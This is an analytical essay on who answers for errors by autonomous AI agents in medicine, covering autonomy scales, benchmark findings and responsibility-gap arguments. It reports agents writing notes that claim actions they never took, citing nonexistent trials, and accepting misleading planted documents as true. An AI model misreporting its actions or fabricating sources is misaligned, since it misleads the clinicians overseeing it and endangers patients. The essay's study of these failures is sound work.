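# Who answers for errors made by autonomous AI agents in medical care and medical training

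## What AI agents do in clinics and training programmes, and what accountability means

An artificial intelligence (AI) agent is a software system that pursues a goal over several steps and acts through tools, such as a patient's health record or a pharmacy's ordering system. Hospitals and clinics use agents to write up consultations, ask insurers to approve treatment, sort patients by urgency and renew prescriptions. Medical schools use them to coach students and mark their work. An agent's mistake can injure a patient or cause a competent student to fail. Accountability is the duty to explain such an outcome and to bear its consequences. Liability, which is narrower, is a legal duty to compensate someone for harm. Who carries these duties is unsettled, partly because people disagree about how much the systems do on their own and partly because "responsible" has several meanings.

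### From advice to action

Older medical software mostly advised. A program that flags a dangerous drug combination, for example, produces a warning, and nothing happens to the patient until a person acts on it. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 223 studies and distinguished agents from other software by the design of the whole system, regardless of the model's abilities. It counted a system as an agent if it did at least one of the following: worked in steps where one result shaped the next, used outside tools or databases, kept a memory of the task, or divided the work among several modules. A language model that only answers a medical question does not qualify, but the test is loose enough to include a chatbot that searches a database before answering. The agents that matter most for liability also take actions with direct effects,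 such as sending an order, booking an appointment or entering a trainee's mark.

Autonomy is the degree to which an agent's output takes effect without a person approving it, and it is separate from skill. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that developers choose how much autonomy an agent has. In their account, a very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, while a simple program that runs calculations unattended in the background all day has a great deal. If they are right, whoever set the level may later have to justify that decision.

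Several groups have proposed scales of autonomy. The scale in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) is the best suited to questions of liability because its levels depend on who authorises the action. The table lists its five levels with uses that fit each.

| Level | What the system does | Who authorises the action | Uses that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A0, informational | Supplies facts | A person decides and acts | A drug reference that a doctor or student consults |
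| A1, advisory | Recommends something for this patient or learner | A person decides and acts | A list of possible diagnoses; a tutor's comments on a practice consultation |
| A2, human-confirmed execution | Prepares an action that is ready to go | A person, for each case, before release | A drafted prescription renewal; marks that a teacher must confirm |
| A3, bounded delegated action | Acts within limits fixed in advance | Nobody, for the individual case | A renewal that goes straight to the pharmacy; marks that go straight to the student's file |
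| A4, adaptive autonomous management | Manages care over time and adapts as it goes | Nobody, for the individual case | None established |

The steps from A1 to A2 and from A2 to A3 matter more than the others on this scale. At A2 the software begins to prepare actions that it could carry out, so a single click can turn its output into treatment. At A3 it can act without that click. Liu and Liu apply the scale to one task in one workflow, never to a whole product, so the same agent can be rated A1 for diagnosis and A3 for appointment reminders. The scale is a proposal, and they say that independent researchers still have to check whether different people would reach the same classification.

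The official US classification, used in billing codes maintained by the American Medical Association (AMA), is different. AMA's *CPT Appendix S*, revised in May 2026, sorts medical software into three classes. Assistive software points to relevant data, augmentative software produces a score or measurement, and autonomous software reaches a clinical conclusion by itself. The autonomous class has three levels. At Level I a physician must accept or reject the software's recommendation, at Level II a physician can cancel an action before it happens, and at Level III the software starts treatment and continues unless a physician steps in. A Level I product is therefore "autonomous" for billing purposes even though it only gives advice and Liu and Liu would place it at A1. AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech* counts 43 codes classified under the scheme, up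 from one in 2021, in fields that include cardiology and insulin dosing. A court or insurer cannot tell from the word "autonomous" alone whether a physician had to approve anything.

### Whether "agentic" systems are autonomous at all

Vendors sell many of these products as "agentic", a word that suggests independent action. Between August and December 2025, Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues asked 20 people in the United States what the word meant to them (*The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now*, 2026). They interviewed developers, people who fit AI systems into hospital routines, and clinicians or students who use them.

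The interviewees did not agree on what an AI agent is. Developers spoke of planning, memory and the use of tools, whereas people closer to patients meant automating a workflow with fixed steps. A professor of medicine called the term "kind of a buzzword". They disagreed much less about autonomy. Nearly everyone said that current systems need continuing human oversight, and one clinical AI researcher described them as "0% autonomous". The uses they thought successful were modest: note-taking during consultations, billing, scheduling and requests for insurers' approval. One interviewee described an assistant for programming deep brain stimulators, the implants that treat movement disorders with electrical pulses. It cut a clinician's work from fifteen minutes per patient to five, and the clinician still reviewed the settings before they took effect.

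Aránguiz Dias and colleagues conclude that confusion over terms lets everyone place responsibility elsewhere. In their account, developers say they only supplied a tool, hospitals point to the vendor's promises, and clinicians remain liable whatever they do with the advice. The argument is plausible, but the interviews are better evidence that people mean different things by "agentic" than that this confusion lets them shift responsibility. The sample included few hospital administrators or regulators, so the evidence for how hospitals deflect blame is thin. It also included few frontline clinicians with little experience of AI.

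The finding that no clinical system acts alone does not hold everywhere. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (Brown and Yamoah, 2026) describes software in Tanzania that reads chest X-rays for tuberculosis and is marketed mainly for places with no trained reader. Patients may be sent for further tests, or sent home, based on a classification that no clinician has checked. In Ghana, mobile phone companies and health platforms run chatbots that record symptoms and give referral advice without a clinician's involvement. The paper draws on published validation studies and deployment guides, not on observation of the clinics, so how often staff check the results in practice remains uncertain. In the United States, Utah opened a prescription-renewal pilot in January 2026, after the interviews, that is meant to end in fully automated refills, although physicians were still reviewing every renewal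 in July, according to *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026).

Much of the disagreement comes from people measuring different things. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) says that no current system is fully autonomous, but it reserves that term for software that runs a whole workflow, from checking the quality of a scan through diagnosis to booking the follow-up. The Tanzanian software performs only one task, but it does so autonomously. It might not even count as an agent under the definition from Xu and colleagues, which excludes static prediction. The brain-stimulator assistant may be an agent with almost no autonomy. Liability is better assessed by task, because a patient's injury usually comes from a particular action, regardless of what else the system was allowed to do.

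AI that acts without human review is still rare in research. *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) classified 8,532 registered trials of medical AI and found 184, about 2%, in which the software worked in a closed loop or adapted its own operation. That count relies on inconsistent registry descriptions, and a stricter label in the same data yields only six trials. Few prospective studies have examined agents in routine care (Ardic, 2026, *Clinical AI agents*), so nobody can yet say with confidence how often they err there.

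### An invented case

A 71-year-old patient might take lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, and spironolactone, a diuretic. Both drugs make the kidneys hold on to potassium. Too much potassium in the blood can disturb the heart's rhythm or stop the heart, so doctors who prescribe the two together order regular blood tests.

An AI agent at the patient's hospital renews both drugs based on a potassium result that is 14 months old. A newer, high result is in an outside laboratory's system that the agent cannot read. A physician approves the renewal in a batch with others without opening the chart, and the patient is hospitalised with dangerously high potassium. The developer had built no check on the age of test results, and the hospital had never connected the laboratory's feed.

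Most of this is plausible. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) describes conventional practices in which a covering clinician works through a queue of renewals with limited review of recent laboratory results. It also reports that gaps between record systems remain widespread, but acknowledges that precise national data on how closely clinicians review each renewal are limited. The state's pilot excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, so under its rules an agent probably would not have handled this patient's renewal.

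The hospital's agent nominally works at A2, since a physician approves each renewal before it goes out. But Liu and Liu require that approval to be explicit, informed and specific to the case. The physician's click was explicit, but it is hard to call it informed, and approving renewals in a batch made it barely specific to any one patient. In practice the agent was working close to A3, and the patient had less protection than A2 is supposed to provide.

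### Four senses of responsibility

Asking who was "responsible" for the hospital stay raises several questions, because the word has several senses. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart illustrated them with a story about a drunken sea captain, which Karin Boxer examines in a chapter of Pulman's *Hart on Responsibility*. The captain was responsible for his passengers' safety because that was his job. He was responsible for the loss of the ship because his drinking caused it, though he blamed the winter storms. The courts held him legally responsible, and he was also morally responsible for the deaths. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) adapts Hart's scheme to AI systems and gives conditions for each sense.

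**Causing harm.** Causal responsibility means only having been a cause. Porter and colleagues suggest a test from legal theory, under which a factor is a cause if it was a necessary element in a set of conditions that together were sufficient for the outcome. Several factors can meet this test at once. In the potassium case, the missing laboratory feed meets it fairly easily, since a working feed would have given the agent the high result. It is harder to say whether the missing check on the result's age and the unopened chart also meet it. Checking the age or opening the chart would have shown that the agent's result was old but would not have supplied the new one, so the patient would have escaped harm only if somebody had then ordered a fresh test or telephoned the laboratory. The agent was also a cause, though, like a storm, it was not to blame. People often take "cause" to imply blame,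 and Porter and colleagues cite NHS England guidance that tells investigators of safety incidents to avoid the word altogether.

**Holding a role with duties.** A physician who signs a renewal has a duty to the patient. The hospital has duties concerning the records its staff and software rely on, and the developer has duties concerning the system's design. Porter and colleagues argue that an AI system can have tasks but not duties, because it is neither a legal person nor able to choose to act otherwise. They add that people should be able to fulfil their duties with the support they have. If the hospital gave the physician half an hour for two hundred renewals, whoever designed the job is partly responsible for the failure.

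**Deserving blame.** A person who helped cause an injury deserves blame only if they had control, meaning they could realistically have acted differently, could have foreseen the consequences, and fell short of a moral duty or of the care that people owe one another. The physician could have opened the chart, unless the workload made that unrealistic, and any physician knows what these drugs do to potassium. The hospital's managers and the developer's engineers never met the patient, but they could have foreseen that old results would turn up in medical records. Some philosophers worry about a responsibility gap, a case in which an AI system causes harm and no person had enough control or knowledge to deserve blame. The potassium case is a poor example of this, because the physician, the managers and the engineers each had a chance to prevent the injury. It does show that when several people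 share the blame, each may deserve only a little.

A party can be legally liable to pay compensation without being to blame for the harm. Porter and colleagues treat causation as a necessary condition of liability, but *What's my role?* (2024) points out that a party can be vicariously responsible without having contributed to the harm. The two positions are compatible if the causal link runs through someone else, such as an employee whose wrongs the employer must pay for.

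### The parties and the routes to compensation

The developer is the company that builds the model or the agent. These may be two companies, as when a hospital software firm builds its agent on another firm's language model. The deployer is the hospital, clinic or training programme that uses the agent. The clinician approves what the agent produces, or supervises it from a distance. A trainee, meaning a student or a junior doctor, may act on an agent's bad advice or be graded wrongly by one. The patient is the person injured and usually the one who sues. Insurers pay many of the claims, so their policy terms influence what hospitals are willing to deploy. Regulators decide which products and practices to allow, and can withdraw permission, but do not usually compensate anyone.

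An injured patient has three main routes to compensation. One is negligence, which is a failure to take reasonable care. The patient must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused an injury of a kind the duty covers. Clinicians are judged against the standard of care, which is what a reasonably competent clinician would have done in the circumstances.

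Product liability makes the maker or seller of a defective product pay for the harm the defect causes. Under strict product liability, the patient must prove the defect and the injury it caused, but not that the maker was careless.

Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for wrongs that its employees commit at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. Because no legal system treats an AI system as a person, the hospital would be vicariously liable in the potassium case only if a human employee had committed a wrong, most obviously the physician who approved the batch.

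## How an agent's error begins and reaches a patient

When an AI agent is involved in an injury, proving the cause usually means working backwards, because a wrong order may be the last of several mistakes, and the first may have happened a dozen steps earlier.

### One run, step by step

A run is one attempt by an agent at one task. In a run to renew a prescription, the agent reads the patient's record, looks up guidance on the drug, and works out whether a renewal is safe. It then calls the software tools that prepare the order, writes the order and a note, and passes both to a physician or another agent.

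The agent works only with what its searches of the record return. *FHIR-AgentBench* (Lee, Bach and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 2,931 clinical questions about real records and found that retrieving the right data was difficult, separately from reasoning about it. A result can be out of date, come from the first page of a longer list, or belong to another patient. The source data can also be wrong. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026), a proposed scheme for reviewing AI failures, includes an illustrative case about methotrexate, a drug that arthritis patients normally take once a week and that can kill if taken daily. The patient's medication history arrived incomplete, the patient reported a daily dose from an outside pill bottle, and the AI based its recommendation on that dose.

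An agent that looks up guidance can still be wrong. The search may miss the relevant guideline, rank a poor source first or return an outdated one, as Kantor (2026) notes in *Agentic artificial intelligence in medicine and biomedical research*. In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a test of agents that deal directly with patients, some agents cited clinical trials that did not exist and gave false reference numbers for PubMed, an index of medical papers.

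An agent can also retrieve the right facts and draw the wrong conclusion. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in a simulated health record on 100 tasks adapted from real consultations between doctors. One failed run concerned a 69-year-old woman with adrenal insufficiency, a shortage of adrenal hormones, whose cause lay outside the glands. The agent found the relevant diagnoses, drugs and blood results, but mistook a high level of renin, an enzyme that helps to control blood pressure, for a sign that the glands themselves had failed. It recommended fludrocortisone, which she did not need and which can raise blood pressure and lower potassium. Across 12 models, reasoning errors accounted for about half of the failed checks and retrieval errors for about an eighth. In the two models compared closely, outright wrong conclusions were rare. More often the agent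 was broadly right but left out a dose, a monitoring plan or a safety warning.

A tool call is a structured request to other software, and one wrong field can specify the wrong patient or dose. Timeouts cause a subtler fault. When confirmation of an order never arrives, the agent receives the same error message whether or not the record system saved the order. Sending it again is correct if the order was not saved, but creates a duplicate if it was. Zhan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) simulated both situations in *MedToolFault and MedGuard*. When one small model followed an ordinary retry rule, it created duplicates in 51 of the 60 tests in which the first order had been saved. Software that compared the record before and after each order prevented the duplicates, but it failed every test in which a saved order took time to appear in the record.

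An agent's notes may describe an action it never took. The agent in the adrenal case wrote that the patient needed an urgent cardiology referral but did not order one. Liu and colleagues found that this was the main way both models they examined closely failed to act. Agents in *PatientAgentBench* also claimed clinical actions without making the matching tool call. A doctor who reads such a note has reason to believe the action was taken.

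An earlier mistake can look like an established fact at the handover. Kantor describes how a coordinating agent can act on something it has invented and pass it to other agents, which then produce queries, documents and orders based on it. Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows*, tested a simpler version by planting a plausible but misleading statement in one outside document per case, such as a transfer letter that put a collapsed lung on the wrong side. Agents opened the altered document in 83% of these runs, whether or not a serious error followed, and 58% of the seriously wrong statements they wrote cited it, so for the most part they had read the document and treated it as true.

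### How small error rates add up

If each step is right with probability *p* and errors are independent, a run of *n* steps has no errors with probability *p*ⁿ. For 20 steps that are each right 99% of the time, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. That chance is about 2% at 99.9% accuracy per step and about 64% at 95%. The best model in the tests by Liu and colleagues made about 42 tool calls per task and completed 46% of the tasks. If every call had to be right and errors were independent, that completion rate would correspond to about 98% accuracy per call, so an agent can fail most of its tasks even when almost every step is right.

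In practice, errors are seldom independent. If all 20 steps rely on the same blood result, for example, they might succeed or fail together. Each step would still be right 99% of the time, but only 1% of runs would contain an error, rather than 18%, and every step in those runs would be wrong. In other cases, one mistake leads to the next. If each step is right 99% of the time when it starts from correct information, 18% of runs still contain a first mistake, and the mistakes that follow make those runs more harmful.

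An agent can also repeat its errors from one run to the next. In Liu and colleagues, the best model completed 28% of tasks on all three attempts and failed about 43% on all three. If its attempts had been independent and the tasks equally hard, those figures would have been about 10% and 15%. It tended to fail the same tasks each time, so running it again would often have repeated the failure. Models from different companies also share some weaknesses. When Eminovic and colleagues ran six agents through 48 scenarios without added safeguards, no agent made a serious error in 21 scenarios, and all six did in three others. A hospital that sends thousands of renewals through one agent may make the same mistake thousands of times, and more often for some groups of patients than for others.

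A second check helps much only if it tends to fail on different cases from the agent. If the check catches 80% of the errors at each step, the share of runs containing an error falls from 18% to about 4%. If it fails on most of the same cases as the agent and catches only 20%, the share falls only to about 15%. Consistent with this, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) found in *First, do NOHARM* that teams of models from different companies gave better medical advice than teams in which one company's models reviewed their own work.

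Eminovic and colleagues added fixed rules and a separate checking model that inspected each entry before the system saved it. The share of runs with a serious error fell from 19.4% to 13.2%, but about two-thirds of the entries this combination blocked were acceptable. A larger checking model, tried with two of the agents, did no better. The researchers suspect that the remaining errors came from misleading material that looked well supported, which a more capable checker would also accept.

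Telling a system to reconsider fixes far fewer errors than explaining what was wrong. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) replayed patients' cases and intervened at a system's first error. A bare instruction to reconsider fixed 24.8% of the errors, while an explained correction fixed 73.6%. But new, unrelated problems serious enough to risk harm followed 30.2% of the explained corrections and 19.7% of the bare instructions. Counting only whether the original error was fixed therefore overstates the benefit of a correction.

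### Tests on simulated and past cases

An early test, *MedAgentBench* (2025), gave agents short tasks in a simulated medical record and allowed one attempt at each, because a single wrong action can have serious consequences in health care. The best model in the original study succeeded 69.67% of the time. According to *Medmarks* (2026), a later model reached 91%, and 98% once developers gave it a memory. These scores offer limited reassurance because, according to *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026), only three of the 300 tasks require a medication order. The same paper notes that the simulated record acknowledges orders without saving them, so the test cannot reveal a duplicate order.

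Newer tests use longer tasks, check what the agent left in the record, or grade the harm its decisions could do.

| Test | Task | Size | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Physicians' tasks in a simulated record | 100 tasks, 12 models | The best model completed 46% of tasks, and 28% on all three attempts |
| Eminovic and colleagues | Radiology documents in a simulated system | 1,638 runs, six agents | Without added safeguards, 7.3% to 27.1% of runs had a serious error |
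| Zhan and colleagues | Record tasks with deliberate tool faults | 255 tasks, nine set-ups of small open models | Agents failed 32.2% to 67.8% of fault tests on tasks they could otherwise do |
| Chen and colleagues | Decisions at successive points in replayed cases | 300 cases, seven systems | Of runs ending in an acceptable diagnosis, 39.6% to 76.2% included a potentially harmful decision, depending on where the cases came from |
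| Wu and colleagues | Written advice on real questions to specialists | 100 cases and 1,000 variants, 24 systems | Advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases |

None of these figures measures how often agents err in a working hospital. Eminovic and colleagues wrote many of their cases to mislead, and warn against reading the results as error rates in routine practice. The percentages from Zhan and colleagues measure how agents cope after a tool fails, not how often tools fail. Liu and colleagues tested models that newer ones have since surpassed. The October 2026 radiology tests included more recent models, among which Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the lowest error rate, 7.3%. However, the tasks differ too much across the studies to show a trend.

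An agent can also make dangerous decisions on the way to a correct final answer. GPT-5.6 Sol reached an acceptable diagnosis in 91.6% of the hospital cases replayed by Chen and colleagues, but 35.2% of those runs included at least one decision that could have done moderate or severe harm. The harm is hypothetical because no patient received the treatment, and people disagree about how to rate it. When ten annotators with clinical backgrounds judged the same 50 errors, their agreement on whether the potential harm was at least moderate was only 0.16, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

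In the studies that grade harm, omissions are a bigger problem than wrong actions. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors in Wu and colleagues' study, and omitted urgent actions were the most common failure that physicians identified in Chen and colleagues' study. In *IatroBench* (2026), all six models scored worse for harm by omission (0.79 to 2.28 on average) than for harm by wrong advice (0.09 to 0.61), although a language model did the scoring. Part of the gap may come from the grading, because the automatic grader that Wu and colleagues used often counted an action as missing if the advice implied it without stating it. Wu and colleagues also calculated that doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of their cases, more than following any of the models. That comparison is relevant where the alternative to an agent is a long wait for a doctor.

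### Results from working clinics

Xu and colleagues found that research on healthcare agents still consists mostly of benchmarks and controlled tests. The most detailed evidence from everyday care is about a simpler product, an advice tool at 16 clinics run by Penda Health in Kenya. The tool comments on a clinician's notes and the clinician decides what to do, so it is advisory on Liu and Liu's scale.

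In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed the records of 1,469 visits from 2024. The tool gave potentially harmful advice in 115 of them, or 7.8%. In 67 of those visits, at least part of the advice appeared in the clinician's final notes. Follow-up found no patient harmed as a result. In 118 visits, the tool also helped remove a risk present in the clinician's first notes.

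As the falling numbers show, an error in a run need not injure anyone. A clinician may reject the advice, a later step may correct it, or the patient may recover despite the wrong drug. When an agent acts without approval, no clinician has the chance to reject the error first, so the Kenyan figures may understate the harm the same rate of bad advice would cause at a higher level of autonomy.

The 7.8% is uncertain. An earlier internal audit, described in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), looked at 100 cases from the same version of the tool and found no unsafe advice. If the true rate had been 7.8%, the chance of that result would have been about 1 in 3,000, so the two reviews probably applied different standards or drew on different kinds of cases.

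*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that followed 9,691 patients in the same clinics in 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of those whose clinicians did not, a difference that chance could easily explain. Independent reviewers linked none of the 33 deaths and hospital admissions to the tool. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the tool's high-severity alerts and rated 42 as at least somewhat unsafe. The trial could have missed rare injuries, because simulations suggested that detecting modest differences in events such as deaths would take more than 100,000 patients.

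There is less evidence on systems that deal with patients directly. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), clinicians who did not know which group they were rating judged 93.7% of sessions with a visit-preparation agent safe at every step, compared with 96.4% in the control group. The difference was not statistically significant. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026), an account of a deployed care agent, reports that advice risking severe harm fell from 0.33% to 0.00% in testing before release. The paper treats this as proof that the risk is gone, but a count of zero cannot establish that. These studies provide little evidence about agents that renew drugs or place orders on their own.

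### Reported injuries

Injuries have happened, but the reports are a poor basis for estimating how often. Gaddas, Ben Dhiab and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in hospitals*, state that failures of AI systems have already harmed patients and cite a table of incidents. Some of their sources concern programs that predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, rather than agents that place orders. Calculating a rate would also require knowing how many times clinicians used the software without incident. Lawsuits over surgical navigation software contain further allegations.

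Harm by omission is especially easy to miss. The hospital in the potassium case would probably record the patient's illness as a known side effect of two common drugs. To report it as an AI failure, somebody would have to know that an agent had prepared the renewal, find the test result it had used and notice the date. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* proposes a form on which clinicians would record what triggered a failure, how the AI went wrong and how the error could affect care. The scheme's five examples are illustrations, so it does not yet add to the count of known injuries.

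### The faults in the potassium case

The error began when the agent read the record and found only the old potassium result. Sound guidance on the two drugs would have required a recent result, but the developer had not built in a check for one. In its reasoning, the agent treated the old value as current. The tool call and the order were correctly formed and had the right patient and drugs, so they would not have triggered an ordinary error message. At the handover, the physician received work that looked finished.

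The hospital could have prevented the injury by connecting the outside laboratory's feed, which would have shown the high result to both the agent and the physician. The developer could have made the agent stop whenever the latest potassium result was too old and ask for a new blood test before any renewal. This check only compares dates and needs no medical judgement from the model. The physician could have opened the chart, seen the date and ordered the test. The physician had the last chance to step in, and the hospital's design depended on the physician's approval to catch whatever the software had missed.

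## Whether a human reviewer can be held responsible for what an agent does

An approval step, like the physician's click in the potassium case, is meant to prevent errors, and it also designates someone to answer for those that remain. Some philosophers doubt that anyone deserves blame for what a learning machine does. Other critics doubt that a person who clicks "approve" has enough control to deserve blame.

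### The argument for a responsibility gap

The argument comes from *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004). With an ordinary machine, people have little trouble assigning responsibility. The manufacturer specifies what the machine will do, and the operating manual passes control to the operator. If the machine works as specified and somebody is hurt, the operator is responsible. If it departs from the specification, the manufacturer is. Matthias argues that learning machines break this arrangement:

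1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose among different actions.
2. A learning machine changes its own rules during use, so its behaviour depends partly on experience that its makers never saw.
3. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator can then predict or control what it does in a particular situation.
4. For some of the harm it causes, therefore, nobody can fairly bear the responsibility.

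Society must either give up such machines, which Matthias thinks unrealistic, or live with the gap.

In one of Matthias's examples, a program learns to recognise lung cancer cells in biopsy images, for use in places that have no senior pathologist. Its programmers made missed cancers very unlikely and accepted more false alarms in return. Matthias says that when the program misdiagnoses a healthy patient with cancer, the programmers are not to blame, because they did the best they could and everyone knew the program's limits. The example supports his argument less well than it seems to, because the programmers chose the balance between the two kinds of error and so had a good deal of control over how often each occurred. If they deserve no blame, it is because they chose sensibly, as the designers of any screening test with a known rate of false alarms might have done.

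Sparrow (2007), in *Killer robots*, reaches a similar conclusion by ruling out each party that might be blamed. Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The programmers are to blame only if they were negligent, and they may have warned the buyers that the aircraft could attack the wrong targets. The officer who launched it accepted a risk, much like an officer who orders artillery fire, but did not choose the target. Blaming the aircraft makes little sense because it is hard to imagine how it could be punished. Sparrow holds that somebody must be answerable for each death in war, and concludes that armies should not use weapons if nobody can be held responsible for the deaths they cause.

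Both arguments depend on strong assumptions about the machine. Sparrow assumes an aircraft that acts for reasons of its own, and no clinical agent does this in the sense the argument requires. Matthias assumes machines that keep learning while in use, but a clinical agent may run on a model that stays the same until its developer releases a new version. Part of Matthias's argument still applies, because even a fixed model can be hard to predict.

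People usually blame someone for a harm if that person could have foreseen harm of that general kind. A driver who speeds past a school and hits a child deserves blame without having known which child would step into the road. In the potassium case, the developer's engineers could not have predicted that particular renewal, but they could have foreseen errors of its kind. By this standard, the gap shrinks to harms of a kind that nobody could reasonably have expected. Such harms are possible, but stale data, wrong doses and duplicate orders are foreseeable.

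### Four gaps, and who might fill them

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that Matthias described only one of several responsibility gaps. The table lists the four they identify, with medical examples.

| Gap | What is missing | How it could arise in medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who deserves blame for the harm | An injury follows from an interaction between two systems that no one could have predicted or prevented |
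| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their actions to one another | A doctor cannot tell a patient why the software reached its diagnosis |
| Public accountability | A public body's ability to explain itself to citizens | A public hospital cannot say how a private company's agent ranks its waiting list |
| Active responsibility | People who recognise their duty to prevent harm and are able and willing to carry it out | Engineers expect the hospital to check the age of test results, and the hospital expects the software to do it |

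Large organisations produced gaps like these long before AI, because many people each contribute a little to an outcome and none of them controls it. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands. The potassium case fits the last row best. People were to blame, but before the injury none of them had treated checking the age of the test result as their job.

People can also be blamed for deciding to use a system at all. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that a manager who puts a car on the road knowing that nobody can adequately predict its behaviour is culpable for what follows, because the manager should have known better. They are less sure that the engineers are culpable, since engineers often have little say in such decisions. A hospital board that approves an agent without asking how often it errs is in much the same position as the manager. The argument does not apply to a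 hospital whose agent errs despite careful testing.

Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* (2024) that a person can be answerable for harm without being at fault. Suppose a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. He deserves no blame, but it would be appalling for him to shrug and drive off. Kiener calls him "strictly morally answerable", meaning that the child's parents may demand an explanation and he owes them one. A person is answerable in this sense if they caused the harm, even in part, and had a duty to guard against harm of that type. Engineers, testers, safety consultants and users can all meet both conditions after a single accident, so Kiener concludes that AI produces an abundance of responsibility where others see a gap.

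Kiener presents this as the best explanation of our reactions to the lorry driver but does not claim to have proved it. It does not settle most of the disagreement about blame, since a person can owe an explanation without deserving blame. It does rule out "the AI did it" as an answer to an injured patient. Kiener acknowledges that coping with so many answerable people is difficult in practice. A patient may receive apologies from many of them but no compensation.

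A third proposal is that someone should accept responsibility beforehand. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could sign a "blank check", agreeing to answer for whatever an autonomous weapon does. Nyholm and Lang similarly argue that the people involved with healthcare AI systems whose workings nobody can inspect should voluntarily take on some responsibility for harms for which they are not strictly to blame. Under either proposal, accepting responsibility has to be a real choice. A medical director who freely decides to introduce an agent can make that choice, but a staff physician whose employer has put an approval button on the screen has not obviously made it by pressing the button.

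### California's ban on blaming the machine

California has dealt with one version of the gap by statute. Assembly Bill 316 (AB 316) added section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code, in force since 1 January 2026. Under it, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI did so autonomously. The bill's author, Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, called it "a simple but powerful guardrail" in *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025).

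By 2025, defendants had rarely argued that an AI system was responsible for its own actions. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025), a briefing for state senators, found no case in which the argument had succeeded. Its one example of an attempt came from Canada, where Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars in damages and fees. The bill was therefore mostly a precaution against future arguments of this kind.

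The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a technology trade group, objected that courts might read the ban as excluding any evidence about how an AI system had behaved. Amendments in September 2025 addressed this by allowing defendants to present evidence about causation, whether the harm was foreseeable, and the share of blame that belongs to others (comparative fault).

These exceptions are wide. The statute stops a company from blaming its software as a legal defense, but it does not make anyone culpable who was not already, and the patient must still prove negligence or a defect in the product. A developer may still make a legal version of Matthias's argument, that nobody could have foreseen what its system did. The statute also does not require anyone to explain the error to the patient.

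If the potassium case came before a California court, the developer and the hospital could not blame the agent, but they could still blame each other and the physician.

### What a reviewer needs in order to have control

Putting a person in charge of each decision may seem a simple way to close the gap, but the more carefully a physician checks each renewal, the less time the agent saves. Matthias dismissed the idea in a footnote. He argued that the cancer program was built for places with no expert available, and that if every machine could have an expert to watch over it, nobody would need the machine. He was right that supervision makes a machine less useful, but he went too far, because checking work can be much quicker than doing it.

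Sparrow accepted that human approval would avoid the problem for a while, but expected military pressure to remove it because a person slows the weapon down. Sparrow also noted that even while approval is required, it may not settle who is responsible. A fighter pilot deciding whether to fire may depend on a computer's icons that label aircraft as friend or foe. If the labels are wrong, the pilot still made the decision, but based it on a judgement the pilot did not make. A physician who approves a renewal from an agent's summary is in a similar position.

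Whether a reviewer is in control depends on the conditions of the job. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci require that at least one person in the chain of design and use understands what the system can and cannot do, knows that they may have to answer for it, and can act on that knowledge. Mache, Klimaschewski and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*, conclude that a "human in the loop" needs authority, competence and opportunities to intervene, not just a nominal role. In practice, a legal duty to provide human oversight achieves little if the reviewer lacks time, information, skill or the power to refuse.

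A reviewer needs enough time to examine the evidence behind a recommendation. The reviewer also needs information from a source other than the agent's own account, or they can only check whether that account is consistent. In the potassium case, even the chart lacked the newer result, so a reviewer with time to read it would still have needed a fresh test.

Skill is harder to secure, because a physician who only supervises may get out of practice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. In the three months before the centres adopted AI detection, the endoscopists found adenomas, bowel growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of the colonoscopies they performed without AI. In the three months afterwards, they found adenomas in 22.4% of those they performed without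 AI. Sánchez calls this an early signal. The study had no comparison group, and a change in the mix of patients could explain some or all of the fall.

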